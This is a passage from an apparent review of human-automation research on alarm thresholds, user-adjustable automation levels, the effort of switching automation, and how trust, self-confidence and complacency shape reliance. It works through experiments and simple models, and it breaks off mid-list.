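The shape of the loss curve may explain this. At the best threshold, flagging a borderline item leads to the same average loss as letting it through. Moving the threshold slightly changes what happens only to items near that border, so it barely increases the average loss. Decision researchers call this a flat maximum, and an early source is von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*. A user can make several small adjustments in the wrong direction with little loss, as long as the threshold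 stays near its best value.

Expected loss rises faster as the threshold moves further from the optimum, so flat maxima limit the loss only from small errors. Many of the errors that Botzer and colleagues found were not small. In the worked example, setting ln β too low by 0.35 raises the expected loss by about 2%. The predictive-value group's average setting was too low by 0.69, which would raise the loss by 8%. The diagnostic-value group's was too low by 1.44, which would raise it by 41%.

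A flat maximum also makes the 1998 result weaker evidence of skill. If a wide range of thresholds would have produced nearly the same score, people could do well without knowing the best one. A third group working at a deliberately poor fixed threshold would help to settle this. If that group did nearly as well as the others, neither the threshold nor who set it mattered much in the task. If it did much worse, the people who set their own thresholds must have been avoiding the bad ones.

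### When the user can also see the danger

The students on the inspection line knew only the colour of each item's light, but a driver with a collision warning can also look at the road. Lehto, Papastavrou and colleagues, in *An experimental comparison of conservative versus optimal collision avoidance warning system thresholds*, model the driver and the warning system as a team. In their model, the best threshold for the team generally differs from the one the formula gives.

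One reason the right alarm threshold is hard to find is that the person should treat the same evidence differently depending on what the alarm does. Meyer and Kuchar give an example in which the person and the alarm are equally sensitive, each with a d′ of 1, and a false alarm costs half as much as a miss. Without an alarm, the person's best threshold (ln β) is −0.69. With one, it is −1.32 when the alarm sounds, so that weaker evidence is enough, and 0.31 when the alarm is silent. The last two values depend on the alarm's threshold, so a user who changes that threshold should also change their own.

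The possible benefit of adding an alarm is often modest. Meyer and Kuchar found that the best combined sensitivity of a person and a yes-or-no alarm is roughly:

combined d′ = √(d′_H² + d′_A² − 0.3 × d′_H × d′_A)

If the person's sensitivity (d′_H) and the alarm's (d′_A) are both 1, their best combined sensitivity is about 1.3. An alarm with half the person's sensitivity adds very little, and someone who trusts it too much can do worse than they would alone. In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people tended to give too little weight to good alarms and too much to worthless ones.

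The best threshold can also differ between users. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, give the example of a collision warning for novice drivers. Novices overlook more hazards than experts, which is a reason to make their warning more sensitive. But they may also brake sharply at false alarms that an expert would ignore, and a less sensitive warning would reduce that risk. Which effect is stronger depends on the drivers and the road, so Gadala and colleagues argue that designers have to find out by testing.

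Researchers tested this with a simulated spell-checker. It highlighted possible mistakes in a text for 47 people to correct, using a more sensitive threshold in some passages and a less sensitive one in others. Which threshold led to fewer errors depended on both the user's ability and the difficulty of the passage. For more able users working on easier passages, the more sensitive threshold reduced errors by 30%. But people were not significantly more likely to prefer the threshold they did better with. With only 47 people, the study could have missed a weak link between preference and performance, so some users may have had a slight sense of which threshold helped them, though evidently not one strong enough to rely on.

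### Preferring a setting and doing well with it

The clearest comparison between satisfaction and accuracy comes from forecasting rather than alarms. In *Influence of user participation on DSS use and decision accuracy*, Lawrence, Goodwin and Fildes (2002) gave people one of two versions of a forecasting program. In one, users could change the look of the screen, try out several forecasting models and pick one. The other selected the best model for them and described the advantage of this. Both groups could then accept the program's forecast or change it by hand.

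People who had picked their own model were much more satisfied with the forecasts. But about half the time they had picked a poor model with large errors, and overall their final forecasts were slightly less accurate than the other group's. Users who picked a nearly optimal model did much better than people who received the optimal one automatically. Choosing a model may have helped them understand it, or stopped them from making its forecasts worse with their own changes. It's also possible that people who were good at forecasting were good at picking models. Giving some users a model that another user had chosen would help separate these explanations.

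*Using warning systems with adaptable thresholds* (Wiczorek and Zirk, 2019) compared two groups doing a simulated computer security task. One group had a warning system with a fixed low threshold, and the other could choose the threshold. Those who could choose trusted the system more, reported a lower workload and responded to more of its alarms, which improved their performance. They generally preferred high thresholds, which produce fewer false alarms.

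This seems to conflict with Meyer and Sheridan's concern that people choose badly because they dislike false alarms. But Wiczorek and Zirk compared users' choices with a low fixed threshold, which is the usual choice in safety-related work because it minimises misses, according to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*. If that threshold was too low for people to take its warnings seriously, users who disliked false alarms could improve on it just by choosing a higher one. The experiment does not show that they found the best threshold or would have beaten a fixed high one. People more willing to take financial risks also chose higher thresholds, so the setting partly reflected their attitude to risk. Whether that is a fault depends on who would be harmed by a missed attack.

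Users can also have a good reason to prefer a threshold that a designer would not have chosen. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a trial of an AI aid that marks arousals (brief disturbances in sleep) on sleep recordings. Its threshold was low, so it marked many arousals that were not there. Of the eight people who tried it, three thought the threshold was appropriate, four wanted it higher and one wanted it lower. One of those who wanted it higher explained that adding a few missed arousals by hand was quicker than checking and deleting many false ones. Users like this one know how much work each kind of mistake creates, which has to go into the formula and which a designer could easily get wrong.

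Even so, six of the eight opposed having a slider to adjust the threshold themselves. Five had wanted a different threshold, so at least three people disagreed with the setting but did not want a slider to change it.

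## The effort of managing the control

Adjusting automation is itself a task, and operators often have to do it when they have the least attention to spare. Someone flying one drone by hand while watching three others first has to notice that the work is becoming too much. They then have to decide which part to hand over, enter the command, and get used to monitoring a drone they were steering a few seconds earlier.

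The effort of managing a control can outweigh the benefit of having a choice. In one experiment, people who could switch on automation whenever they wanted reported a higher workload than people who received the same automation at the same times without asking for it.

### Ten seconds of help at the press of a button

*A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* reports two NASA-funded experiments by Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, each with 40 undergraduates. Participants did several jobs at once on a computer, as a pilot would. They used a joystick to keep a moving circle on a set of cross hairs, and turned pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at 2,500 gallons. They also watched four gauges that an automatic system normally corrected. The system failed to correct 10% of the faults for some participants and 35% for others, and they had ten seconds to catch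 each failure. After 20 minutes of practice, everyone completed three 15-minute trials. At the end of each trial, the researchers asked for the readings on five other dials around the screen.

Only the joystick task switched between manual and automatic control. In the first experiment, a computer used electrical activity at the scalp to estimate how engaged half of the participants were, and switched the task to keep their engagement steady. Bailey and colleagues yoked each of the other participants to one of these people, so their joystick task switched at the same times as their partner's, regardless of their own brain activity.

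In the second experiment, half of the participants could press the space bar to automate the joystick task for ten seconds. The researchers told them to do this when they felt their performance slipping, and as often as they needed to. Their yoked partners received the same periods of automation but could not trigger them.

Yoking separates the effort of choosing from the value of the automation, because yoked partners get the same amount of help as the button users, at the same points in the task. The comparison should even favour the button users, who got help when they wanted it. If choosing took no effort, they should have done at least as well as their partners.

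They did not. The table gives the averages for the 36 people in each experiment whose results the researchers analysed, after they excluded four who could not do the tasks adequately:

| Measure | Experiment 1: switched by brain activity | Experiment 1: yoked partners | Experiment 2: own button | Experiment 2: yoked partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick error | 29.8 | 28.1 | 33.6 | 27.2 |
| Fuel error | 159.8 | 146.3 | 182.8 | 127.7 |
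| Automation failures caught | 87% | 77% | 89% | 82% |
| Dials recalled correctly | 68% | 61% | 64% | 71% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0–100) | 58.6 | 63.3 | 73.5 | 60.5 |

People with a button had 43% more error on the fuel task than their partners (F(1,28) = 11.82, p = .002). They also rated their workload 13 points higher (F(1,28) = 6.53, p = .016), a difference of almost one standard deviation. The two groups did not differ significantly on the other measures.

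In the first experiment, none of the overall differences between the groups was significant. But participants whose questionnaire answers suggested a tendency towards complacency about automation recalled fewer dials than less complacent participants if they were yoked to someone else's schedule, and about as many if their own brain activity controlled the switching.

Bailey and colleagues also compared the two groups that controlled the automation. People who used the button reported a significantly higher workload than those who controlled it through brain activity (p = .006). The two groups were in separate experiments, so they could have differed in other ways. But the yoked groups from the two experiments gave similar ratings, 63.3 and 60.5, which suggests that both samples found the basic tasks about equally demanding. The journal version, *Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System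 and a Manual Adaptable System* (Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, 2006), reports that people with the brain-based system were more aware of the dials.

Among the button users, those who switched more often had more joystick error (R² = .693) and a higher workload (R² = .288). Bailey and colleagues suggest that calling up the automation distracted people from the joystick. However, they had told participants to press the button when their performance slipped, so poor joystick control could equally have caused the extra presses. The statistics also seem to count each of the 18 people once per trial, giving 54 observations, although participants rated their workload only once. With 18 observations, the same link between switching and workload would have a p-value of about .02, still significant but much less certain. The yoked comparison is better evidence that choosing takes effort, because it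 doesn't depend on why some people pressed more than others.

### How much the ten-second limit matters

The ten-second limit was the average length of an automatic period in the first experiment, where the computer did the switching, so starting a short period took participants no effort. In the second experiment, every ten seconds of help required another decision and another press, and participants soon had to attend to the joystick task again.

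Having to press again every ten seconds must have added work for the heaviest users. Some had the automation on for up to 40% of the 45-minute session, which would take about 108 presses. With a switch that stayed on, they could have had the same amount of help with far fewer presses. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that a longer period, or one whose length the operator chose, might have suited people better.

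But most participants used the automation only about 7% of the time. That is roughly 19 presses in 45 minutes, which seems too few for the presses themselves to account for a 13-point difference in workload. More likely, participants found it demanding to keep asking themselves whether they needed help. Watching for slipping performance may also have made them more conscious of their mistakes, so that they rated the work as harder than it was, but that wouldn't explain why they also did worse on the fuel task.

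The experiment therefore shows the burden of one demanding kind of control, and probably overstates the burden of a switch that stays where the user puts it. Repeating the experiment with such a switch, again with yoked partners, would show the size of any overstatement.

A recent US Army experiment used software to detect when users needed help, which spared them much of that work. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), 24 army aviators did a similar set of tasks while software estimated their workload from the tasks they had to do. When the estimate was too high, the software either automated a task itself or lit up a switch to suggest that the aviator do so. Average workload ratings were almost the same, at about 61 with suggestions and 62 with automatic switching, although Vogl and colleagues had warned that suggestions impose a "decision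 burden" because the aviator must evaluate each one. Scores on the radio and fuel tasks were higher with suggestions.

This fits the idea that much of the effort in the earlier experiment came from watching for the right moment. It isn't a direct test, because there were no yoked partners and the timing and amount of automation could differ between conditions.

### When it is better to leave an aid unused

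If using a control takes effort, a skilled operator will sometimes do better without it. A computer can multiply 28 by 34 far faster than a person, but writing a program for that one calculation would take longer than doing it by hand. Kirlik (1993), in *Modeling strategic behavior in human-automation interaction*, uses a mathematical model to work out when automation isn't worth the effort of using it.

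The model came from a puzzling experiment, which *Acquisition and Production of Skilled Behavior in Dynamic Decision-Making Tasks* (Kirlik, 1991) describes in detail. Five people each flew a simulated scout helicopter while typing commands to four other aircraft. The scout had an autopilot, but it flew at no more than 75% of the top manual speed and used more fuel. None of the five used it as the designers expected, which was to fly by hand, switch to the autopilot whenever they had to type, and then take over again. Two people used the autopilot almost all the time and one hardly ever used it. The other two used both modes, but were no more likely to use the autopilot while typing than at other times.

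Setting the autopilot took 5 to 10 seconds, because the pilot had to mark a destination on a map and press a button. Most of the typing took only 5 to 15 seconds. Some of it was urgent, and a delay could mean losing one of the other helicopters.

Kirlik's model has six inputs. Three describe the interrupting task: how often it comes up, how long it lasts, and the penalty for delaying it. The other three describe the aid: how long it takes to switch on, how long it takes to switch off, and how well it performs compared with the person. The model finds the strategy with the highest average score over a long period.

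In Kirlik's main example, typing takes 10 seconds on average, with 40 seconds between one typing job and the next. The autopilot earns 1 point a second. Suppose that the pilot earns 1.4 points a second by hand, but nothing while typing or changing modes. Switching the autopilot off takes one second, and switching it on takes S seconds. The average scores are then:

- Always using the autopilot: 1 point a second.
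- Always flying by hand: (40 × 1.4) / (40 + 10) = 1.12 points a second.
- Using the autopilot only while typing: (40 × 1.4 + 10 × 1) / (40 + S + 10 + 1) = 66 / (51 + S) points a second.

If delaying the typing has a cost, the pilot also loses points for each of the S seconds. The third strategy then gives these scores, which the pilot should compare with the 1.12 from always flying by hand:

| Time to switch the autopilot on | No cost of delay | 2 points lost per second of delay | 5 points lost per second of delay |
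|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.27 | 1.23 | 1.17 |
| 3 seconds | 1.22 | 1.11 | 0.94 |
| 8 seconds | 1.12 | 0.85 | 0.44 |

With a one-second set-up, the designers' strategy is the best of the three in every column. The real autopilot took about eight seconds to set up. At that speed, the strategy does as well as flying by hand when delay carries no penalty, but much worse when the typing is urgent. A pilot who could fly no better than the autopilot should leave it on. Kirlik concludes that the three people who stuck to one mode may have been acting sensibly. Berg and Sheridan found a similar reluctance in a 1985 flight simulation, where the benefits of an autopilot did not justify the time and effort of engaging it.

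The model may also explain why operators in other experiments rarely switched levels. However, it doesn't show that the helicopter pilots reasoned this way, and there were only five of them. Kirlik could not measure precisely how much a delay lowered the score, so the 2 and 5 points are illustrations. The model includes lost time but not mental effort, which could make switching unattractive even when it would raise the score. If the time spent deciding counts as part of the set-up, even a control with a single button can be slow to use.

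Another simplification is that the typing jobs arrive at random, so the pilot cannot predict them. Real operators often know when they will be busy. An airline pilot can enter the settings for an approach while the aircraft is still cruising, when the pilot can easily spare a few seconds of attention.

### Effort that continues after a switch

When the level of automation changes, the operator also has to get used to a different job. Rowan (2023), in *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, measured how long this takes. Forty people, most of them military officers, worked for 20 minutes on a later version of the tasks that Bailey and colleagues used. The joystick task switched between manual and automatic after 5, 10 and 15 minutes, and an eye tracker recorded pupil size, which increases with mental effort.

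Rowan compared pupil size before and after a switch. Pupils were larger afterwards when the comparison covered 5, 15 or 30 seconds on either side, but the difference was not significant at 60 seconds. Rowan concludes that a switch can raise workload for up to 30 seconds, even when it makes the job easier in the long run.

Performance didn't change significantly around the switches. People may have kept up their scores by briefly trying harder, although the software recorded only five-second averages and could have missed a short lapse. Fifteen of the 40 participants did not immediately notice that the joystick task had become automatic, despite training and six visible or audible signs from the system.

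Rowan then added this effort to a computer model of the participants' workload, using software called IMPRINT. It assigns a level of demand to each task and adds up the demands of simultaneous tasks. The original model included no demand for the switch itself. Rowan gave it a demand of 7.6, compared with 11.3 for using the joystick by hand and 1.7 for monitoring it in automatic mode. Predicted average workload over the whole session rose by 4% to 8%, depending on the order of the conditions.

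Adding a demand to the model would be expected to raise its total, so that increase is not independent evidence that switching takes effort. Rowan also had to take the 7.6 figure from the software's standard values, because the experts who had rated the other tasks had no experience of these switches. The model is useful for planning, because a designer who counts only the work that automation removes will expect immediate relief and may schedule a switch just before an operator needs to concentrate on something else.

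Rowan's participants did not choose when to switch, so some of the effort may have come from surprise. People who press the button themselves know that a change is coming. Even so, the result suggests another problem with the ten-second limit. If people need up to 30 seconds to adjust to a new arrangement, Bailey and colleagues' participants had to return to the joystick before they had adjusted to working without it.

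### Handing over a whole job at once

An operator can avoid many small adjustments by giving the machine a larger job. In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, Miller and Parasuraman (2007) propose that people should delegate to automation much as they delegate to other people. This requires the operator and the machine to share a description of the work that breaks each job into smaller tasks. The operator can then hand over a job at whatever level of detail suits the situation.

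In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, Miller (2005) compares delegating to automation with asking an assistant to arrange a trip. The traveller can say only that they need to be in Los Angeles on Monday, or can specify the booking site, a non-stop flight, a car and a hotel. The longer instruction gives the traveller more control but takes more work, and a traveller who makes every decision saves little beyond typing in the bookings. Miller argues that delegation saves work only if the person gives up some authority over how to do the job.

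Keeping track of what the machine does also takes effort. Miller argues in *Delegation and transparency* (2014) that an automated system usually cannot save people any mental effort if they have to know everything it is doing and why. More control and more information can both be worth having, but both take up more of the operator's attention.

Miller and Parasuraman's proposed solution, Playbook, is modelled on team sports, where a coach can call a rehearsed play by name. It stores plans that an operator can call in the same way. In one of Miller's examples, a play called "Overfly target" sends a drone to photograph a place. The operator can call the whole play and let the software choose an aircraft and a route. They can also give separate commands for getting an aircraft into the air and flying it to the target, or enter the route one point at a time.

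A play doesn't have to give the machine complete freedom. Miller describes seven degrees of authority, from full to none, and most of them match levels on Sheridan's scale. One that doesn't is "Monitor", in which the person does the planning and the machine only offers criticism. Different parts of a play can have different degrees, so the operator might approve the choice of aircraft but give the machine full authority over the route. This gives fine control but adds many more settings to consider. A play with four parts and seven degrees for each has 2,401 combinations, which nobody could compare while managing a drone in trouble. Requiring approval for every part avoids that comparison but brings back the interruptions. With AI agents, a stream of such requests can lead users to approve them without much thought.

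Prepared plays reduce this effort because people can make most of the decisions beforehand. In Kirlik's terms, the plays shorten the set-up time. If the helicopter pilots had been able to start a stored route in one second instead of eight, using the autopilot only while typing would have been the best strategy in all three columns of the table. Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) report in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* that an interface of this general kind improved performance when people supervised several robots.

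An operator with a playbook still has to notice when to call a play, check that it suits the situation, and keep track of the mission afterwards. If a stored route crosses airspace that closed that morning, the operator has to spot the problem and either add a restriction or enter a new route by hand. That could take longer than flying without the play, and the operator may not spot the problem until the drone is in the air.

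## How trust, self-confidence and complacency distort the setting

People tend to hand a job to a machine when they trust it more than they trust themselves. This works well if both judgements are accurate, but an error in either can lead to a poor setting. People can also leave the level of automation too high for a long time, because those who check a machine less see fewer of its failures.

### Trust minus self-confidence

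Lee and Moray found this pattern in experiments published in 1992 and 1994. Operators ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers, and could use each controller or do its work by hand. They rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in running the plant manually. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) combined these ratings with each operator's general leaning for or against automation. The resulting model explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the controllers. Some of that accuracy may reflect habit, since Gao and Lee (2006) note in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* that use also depended on how much the operator had used the controller before.

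As a formula, the rule is:

preference for automation = trust in the machine − confidence in oneself

The operator uses the machine if the result is positive and works by hand if it is negative. Suppose a controller makes 85% of its adjustments correctly and the operator would get 75% right. Later a sensor wears out, and the controller's accuracy falls to 65%.

| Controller's true rate | Operator's true rate | What the operator believes | Trust minus self-confidence | Choice |
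|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 75% | Both rates correctly | 85 − 75 = +10 | Automatic (right) |
| 85% | 75% | The controller gets only 65% right | 65 − 75 = −10 | Manual (too low) |
| 85% | 75% | "I get 95% right" | 85 − 95 = −10 | Manual (too low) |
| 85% | 75% | Both rates are 10 points higher than they are | 95 − 85 = +10 | Automatic (right) |
| 65% | 75% | Both rates correctly | 65 − 75 = −10 | Manual (right) |
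| 65% | 75% | The controller still gets 85% right | 85 − 75 = +10 | Automatic (too high) |
| 65% | 75% | "I get only 55% right" | 65 − 55 = +10 | Automatic (too high) |

Each wrong choice in the table causes ten extra mistakes per 100 adjustments. But wrong beliefs don't always lead to a wrong choice. Operators still choose correctly if they overrate themselves and the machine equally, or if their error is smaller than the true difference in performance. When the operator and the machine perform almost equally well, a small error can reverse the choice, but the wrong choice then does little harm.

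Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call the two errors misuse, which is relying on automation too much, and disuse, which is rejecting automation that would help. Lee and See give an example of each in *Trust in automation*. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a faulty navigation system for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) adds that people may make either error simply because they don't realise they have a choice.

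Misjudging one's own skill can matter as much as misjudging the machine. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. In another, a car navigation aid's errors reduced drivers' trust in it and their use of it more in a familiar city, where they were confident of finding their own way, than in an unfamiliar one.

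Trust and self-confidence also affect whether people delegate to AI assistants. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people ten rounds each of grammar checking, trip planning and answering questions about pictures. In each round, participants could answer themselves or delegate to a simulated AI. They also rated, from 0 to 100, the AI's chance of being right next time and their own confidence. In a model that included both ratings, a 10-point rise in belief in the AI raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, while a 10-point rise in self-confidence lowered them by about 14%.

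### Why the choice lags behind the facts

Operators switch later than the simple rule implies. In Gao and Lee's model, this is because trust changes gradually and because people switch only when the difference between trust and self-confidence passes a threshold, rather than as soon as one exceeds the other. In the version fitted to an experiment, trust at each step is the average of its previous value and the operator's current estimate of the machine's capability. The threshold is 0.27, and beliefs about capability start at values of up to 1.

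Suppose an operator's self-confidence stays at 0.8 and a fault cuts the machine's capability from 0.9 to 0.4. If the operator sees this clearly and we ignore random fluctuations, trust falls from 0.9 to 0.65 and then to 0.525. Trust minus self-confidence goes from +0.1 to −0.15 and then to −0.275, so the operator takes over at the second step, one step later than someone following the simple rule.

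Now suppose an engineer repairs the machine. The operator's trust rises back towards 0.9, but the difference never exceeds 0.1. This is below the threshold, so the operator keeps working by hand even though the machine is better. A small advantage may not be enough to make users return to automation once they have switched to manual control.

The model explained 74% to 79% of the variation in automation use in four conditions of a study with 24 people. Gao and Lee chose some of its values by searching for a good fit, so this is better evidence that the model can describe the behaviour than that it can predict it. The threshold did seem necessary. Without one, the simulated operators kept switching back and forth, while with a threshold of 0.7 they never changed their first choice. The real operators mostly stayed in one mode for a whole four-minute trial but changed modes between trials.

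Recovery is harder still when people can see how well a machine works only by using it. Air traffic controllers can watch how a radar performs even if they don't accept its information, but someone sorting pages by hand can't judge a photocopier's automatic sorting. In Gao and Lee's simulations, operators returned to repaired automation sooner when they could observe it while working in manual mode. Lee and See suggest that being unable to observe the automation without using it may be one reason why trust in an automatic pump controller did not fully recover after its reliability improved.

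### When people stop checking

Once people have handed over a task, they also have to decide how closely to watch it. In an experiment published in 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested how well people caught an automated system's failures while doing other work. The system's reliability was constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system were substantially worse at detecting failures than those with the variable one. When monitoring was their only task, people did not become complacent and detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied.

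Inexperience does not seem to explain this. Lee and See report that the experiment gave the same result when repeated with highly experienced pilots and with less frequent failures. Poor screen layout does not seem to explain it either. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reports that two attempts to cure complacency by moving the monitoring display to the centre of the screen failed.

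In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey explained complacency as people shifting their attention towards the tasks they do by hand. Manual tasks go wrong quickly when neglected, while an automated task usually carries on. This would explain why people monitor automation well when they have nothing else to do. Eye-tracking studies that Merritt and colleagues cite support this account, because people who missed automation failures had looked less at the automated part of the display.

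Not checking the automation can also be the right decision. Suppose that each check takes five seconds and always catches a failure, and that an uncaught failure wastes ten minutes. Checking saves time on average only if the system fails more than once in 120 uses. With a more reliable system, it is sensible to skip the checks and miss an occasional failure. Lee and See give this kind of trade-off as a rival explanation for the missed failures in the experiments. Counting missed failures is not enough to tell the two explanations apart, so researchers have to compare how often people check with how often they should.

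### Measuring who is prone to complacency

Researchers have mostly measured people's tendency towards complacency with the Complacency Potential Rating Scale, a questionnaire from the early 1990s. Respondents rate how far they agree with statements, for example that they feel safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a bank teller. Merritt and colleagues argue that these statements mainly measure trust in particular machines, some of them now obsolete. Such trust doesn't necessarily make someone complacent, since a person can trust cash machines and still check every receipt.

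Merritt and colleagues therefore wrote ten new statements about using and monitoring automation, many about heavy workloads, and tested them on 475 people online. The statements fell into two groups, one about using automation to lighten the load and the other about monitoring it. Participants then read imaginary situations and reported how often they would check the automation in each. Only the monitoring statements correlated significantly with these answers. The correlation was −0.42, so attitudes to monitoring accounted for about 18% of the differences in participants' complacency in the imaginary situations.

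That is useful for a short questionnaire, but the test was easy, because people who have just said that monitoring matters may feel they should say they would do it. The study did not observe anyone monitoring a real system, so it can't show whether the scale would identify the users most likely to miss a failure.

### What a higher setting gains and loses

A user who chooses a higher level of automation gets the benefits and drawbacks at different times. In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch and colleagues analysed 18 experiments and found that more automation improves results while it works and worsens them when it fails. It also worsened situation awareness and tended to reduce workload, though the workload pattern was weaker. The analysis summarised results by their statistical significance, so it is better evidence for the direction of these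 effects than for their size.

The harm was most likely when automation moved from helping people analyse information to helping them choose an action. Operators tend to prefer middle levels of automation, such as a system that proposes an action and waits for approval. The person still makes the final decision, but the system is already helping to choose the action. Users may see such a level as a cautious compromise when it already carries much of the risk.

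In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) compared two degrees of automation in an air traffic control simulation, where 204 students had to prevent aircraft from coming too close together. For half of them, the system highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths and left the students to judge whether each pair would conflict. For the other half, the system resolved conflicts by itself. Both systems missed the same six of 30 conflicts.

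Students with the more automated system took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed than students with the highlighting system, but they resolved about as many. Their workload was slightly but not significantly lower (p = .08). They also trusted their system almost one standard deviation more, although it was no more reliable. Because Griffiths and colleagues assigned the systems at random, the difference in trust must have come from the kind of automation or how the students experienced it. One possible reason is that the highlighting system also marked pairs that were not in conflict, which reminded its users of its limits.

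Everyday experience may lead users to favour high settings, because they notice the saved effort in every routine task but the slower recovery only when something fails. A user who judges a setting by a week without failures will underestimate how much it slows recovery.

### How a high setting can hide its own failures

These findings suggest a feedback loop. A user raises the level of automation, checks the system less and notices fewer failures. Their trust then stays high or grows, so they keep the setting or raise it again. Lee and See describe much of this loop: greater trust leads to less vigilant monitoring, which leads to more trust. In Lee's thesis, operators monitored automation more often when they distrusted it, which supports one part of the loop.

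Suppose a system gets one job in 50 wrong, with no immediate sign of trouble. A user who checks all of the first 200 jobs will find about four failures, but one who checks only 20 has a 67% chance of finding none. If this second user concludes that the system is almost perfect and stops checking, the next 200 jobs will give them no evidence that they are wrong.

Users can check less without distorting their beliefs. A careful user who checked only 20 of 200 jobs would know that 20 passes prove little, because a system that fails one time in ten would still pass all 20 checks 12% of the time. The loop becomes harmful when users count the 180 unchecked jobs as successes, which is easy to do when nothing seems to have gone wrong.

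Low settings can also reinforce themselves. People who turn automation off after an early failure may never see it work well, so they have no reason to turn it back on. Lee and See cite a study in which a poor start lowered people's trust and use even after the system became more reliable. Whether someone stops using a system or stops checking it may depend partly on luck, such as whether they see it fail on the first day.

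### Whether experience corrects the mistake

The loop should break when failures are obvious, as they were in the driving simulator described earlier, where drivers soon began turning off the unreliable systems.

In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, the AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on questions about pictures. After every round, participants saw the AI's answer and the correct one, even if they had answered themselves. They revised their estimates of the AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the mathematical rule for updating beliefs in light of evidence. For example, if someone thinks the AI is right 80% of the time and holds this belief as firmly as if they had already seen nine answers, one wrong answer should lower their estimate to 72%. A typical participant would have lowered it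 to about 76%.

Biswas and colleagues estimated how firmly people held their beliefs by asking beforehand how they would react to one right or wrong answer. Errors in these estimates would make people look less responsive than they were, so the true shortfall may be smaller than half. Even so, the results suggest that showing people every failure does not correct their beliefs immediately.

People also carried beliefs from one task to the next. If they ended one task rating the AI 10 points higher, they started the next rating it about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as an error because the tasks were unrelated, though a user may reasonably expect a system that is good at one task to be somewhat better at others. Carrying beliefs over is more dangerous if one setting covers all the tasks, since success with grammar could then lead someone to give an AI too much freedom with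 travel bookings.

People may learn less from failures that do no harm. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people identified pictures they had seen before, with advice from an automated aid. The aid's failures reduced trust more when the person's final answer was wrong. Someone who catches an AI's mistake just in time may therefore lower their trust too little, even though the mistake is as much evidence about the AI's reliability as one that causes an accident.

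The study by Griffiths and colleagues counts against the simplest version of the loop, in which rising trust makes people worse at catching failures. When students' trust rose by one point on a ten-point scale, their odds of resolving a conflict that the automation had missed were 1.36 times higher. The researchers suggest that higher trust may have reflected a better understanding of when the automation would fail. Tiredness could also explain the result, because students did worse when they were more tired than usual and the analysis of trust did not adjust for fatigue. An earlier study by the same group found that rising trust slowed responses, but the 2025 experiment did not reproduce this.

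However, an alarm sounded whenever the students failed to prevent a conflict, so they learned about failures they had overlooked. They also could not change their level of automation. A stronger test would let people choose the level, hide the failures they did not check for, and track their choices over several weeks. A second group would do the same but receive a report of every failure. If only the first group kept its automation level too high, the likely cause would be that its members had not seen enough of the failures. The remedy would then be to show people failures, for instance during training.

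### When there is no correct level of trust

All of this assumes that trust has a correct level, set by how reliable the machine is. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers apply this idea too widely. They think it suits problems with known options and a way to tell whether an answer is right better than it suits open-ended decisions, where the goals may be unclear and the person's preferences may change along the way, sometimes because of the AI.

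In one example, a hiker in fog asks an AI which of two paths to take. The AI correctly recommends the shorter one, but that path has no shelter, and the hiker slips in a storm and is injured. The hiker was right to trust the AI about distance, but distance was only part of the problem, and waiting or turning back might have been better than taking either path.

Benk and Sokol distinguish between making a choice and deciding how to make it. Setting a level of automation means deciding how choices will be made, and people often do this before they know which choices will come up. An accurate view of the machine's reliability is not enough to choose the right level, which also depends on the stakes and the effort of checking.

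Their objection hardly excuses a plant operator who leaves a faulty controller running, because the product shows whether the controller works. It matters more when someone asks a chatbot whether to change careers. Researchers can measure whether that person trusts the chatbot too much about salaries or training costs, but they have no success rate for the advice as a whole.

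## Results under user-chosen, machine-chosen and fixed levels

Letting people choose the level of automation does not reliably improve their results. In the experiments that test this, people who could choose did better on some measures and worse on others. They sometimes felt more confident, and few disliked having the choice.

There is little evidence for a field this old. Hauptman, Flathmann and McNeese (2024), in *Adapting to the human*, found 60 articles to review from a decade of research on adaptive autonomy. Far fewer studies cover levels that users change themselves. Melman, Weijerman and colleagues (2022), in *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle*, quote an earlier review, which concluded that research had shown performance and workload benefits for adaptive automation but not for adaptable automation.

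### Choosing a level or having one assigned

Thropp and colleagues let students choose their level of automation in one experiment but not in another. Students had to detect the shorter signals in three tasks, one with vertical lines on a screen, one with tones and one with both. Target lines lasted 125 milliseconds and the others 250, while target tones lasted 200 milliseconds and the others 250. A computer also judged each signal and was right 90% of the time.

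They could choose among four levels:

1. The student judges every signal without help.
2. The student answers, then learns the computer's answer and can change their own.
3. Level 2 applies to signals on the left and level 4 to signals on the right.
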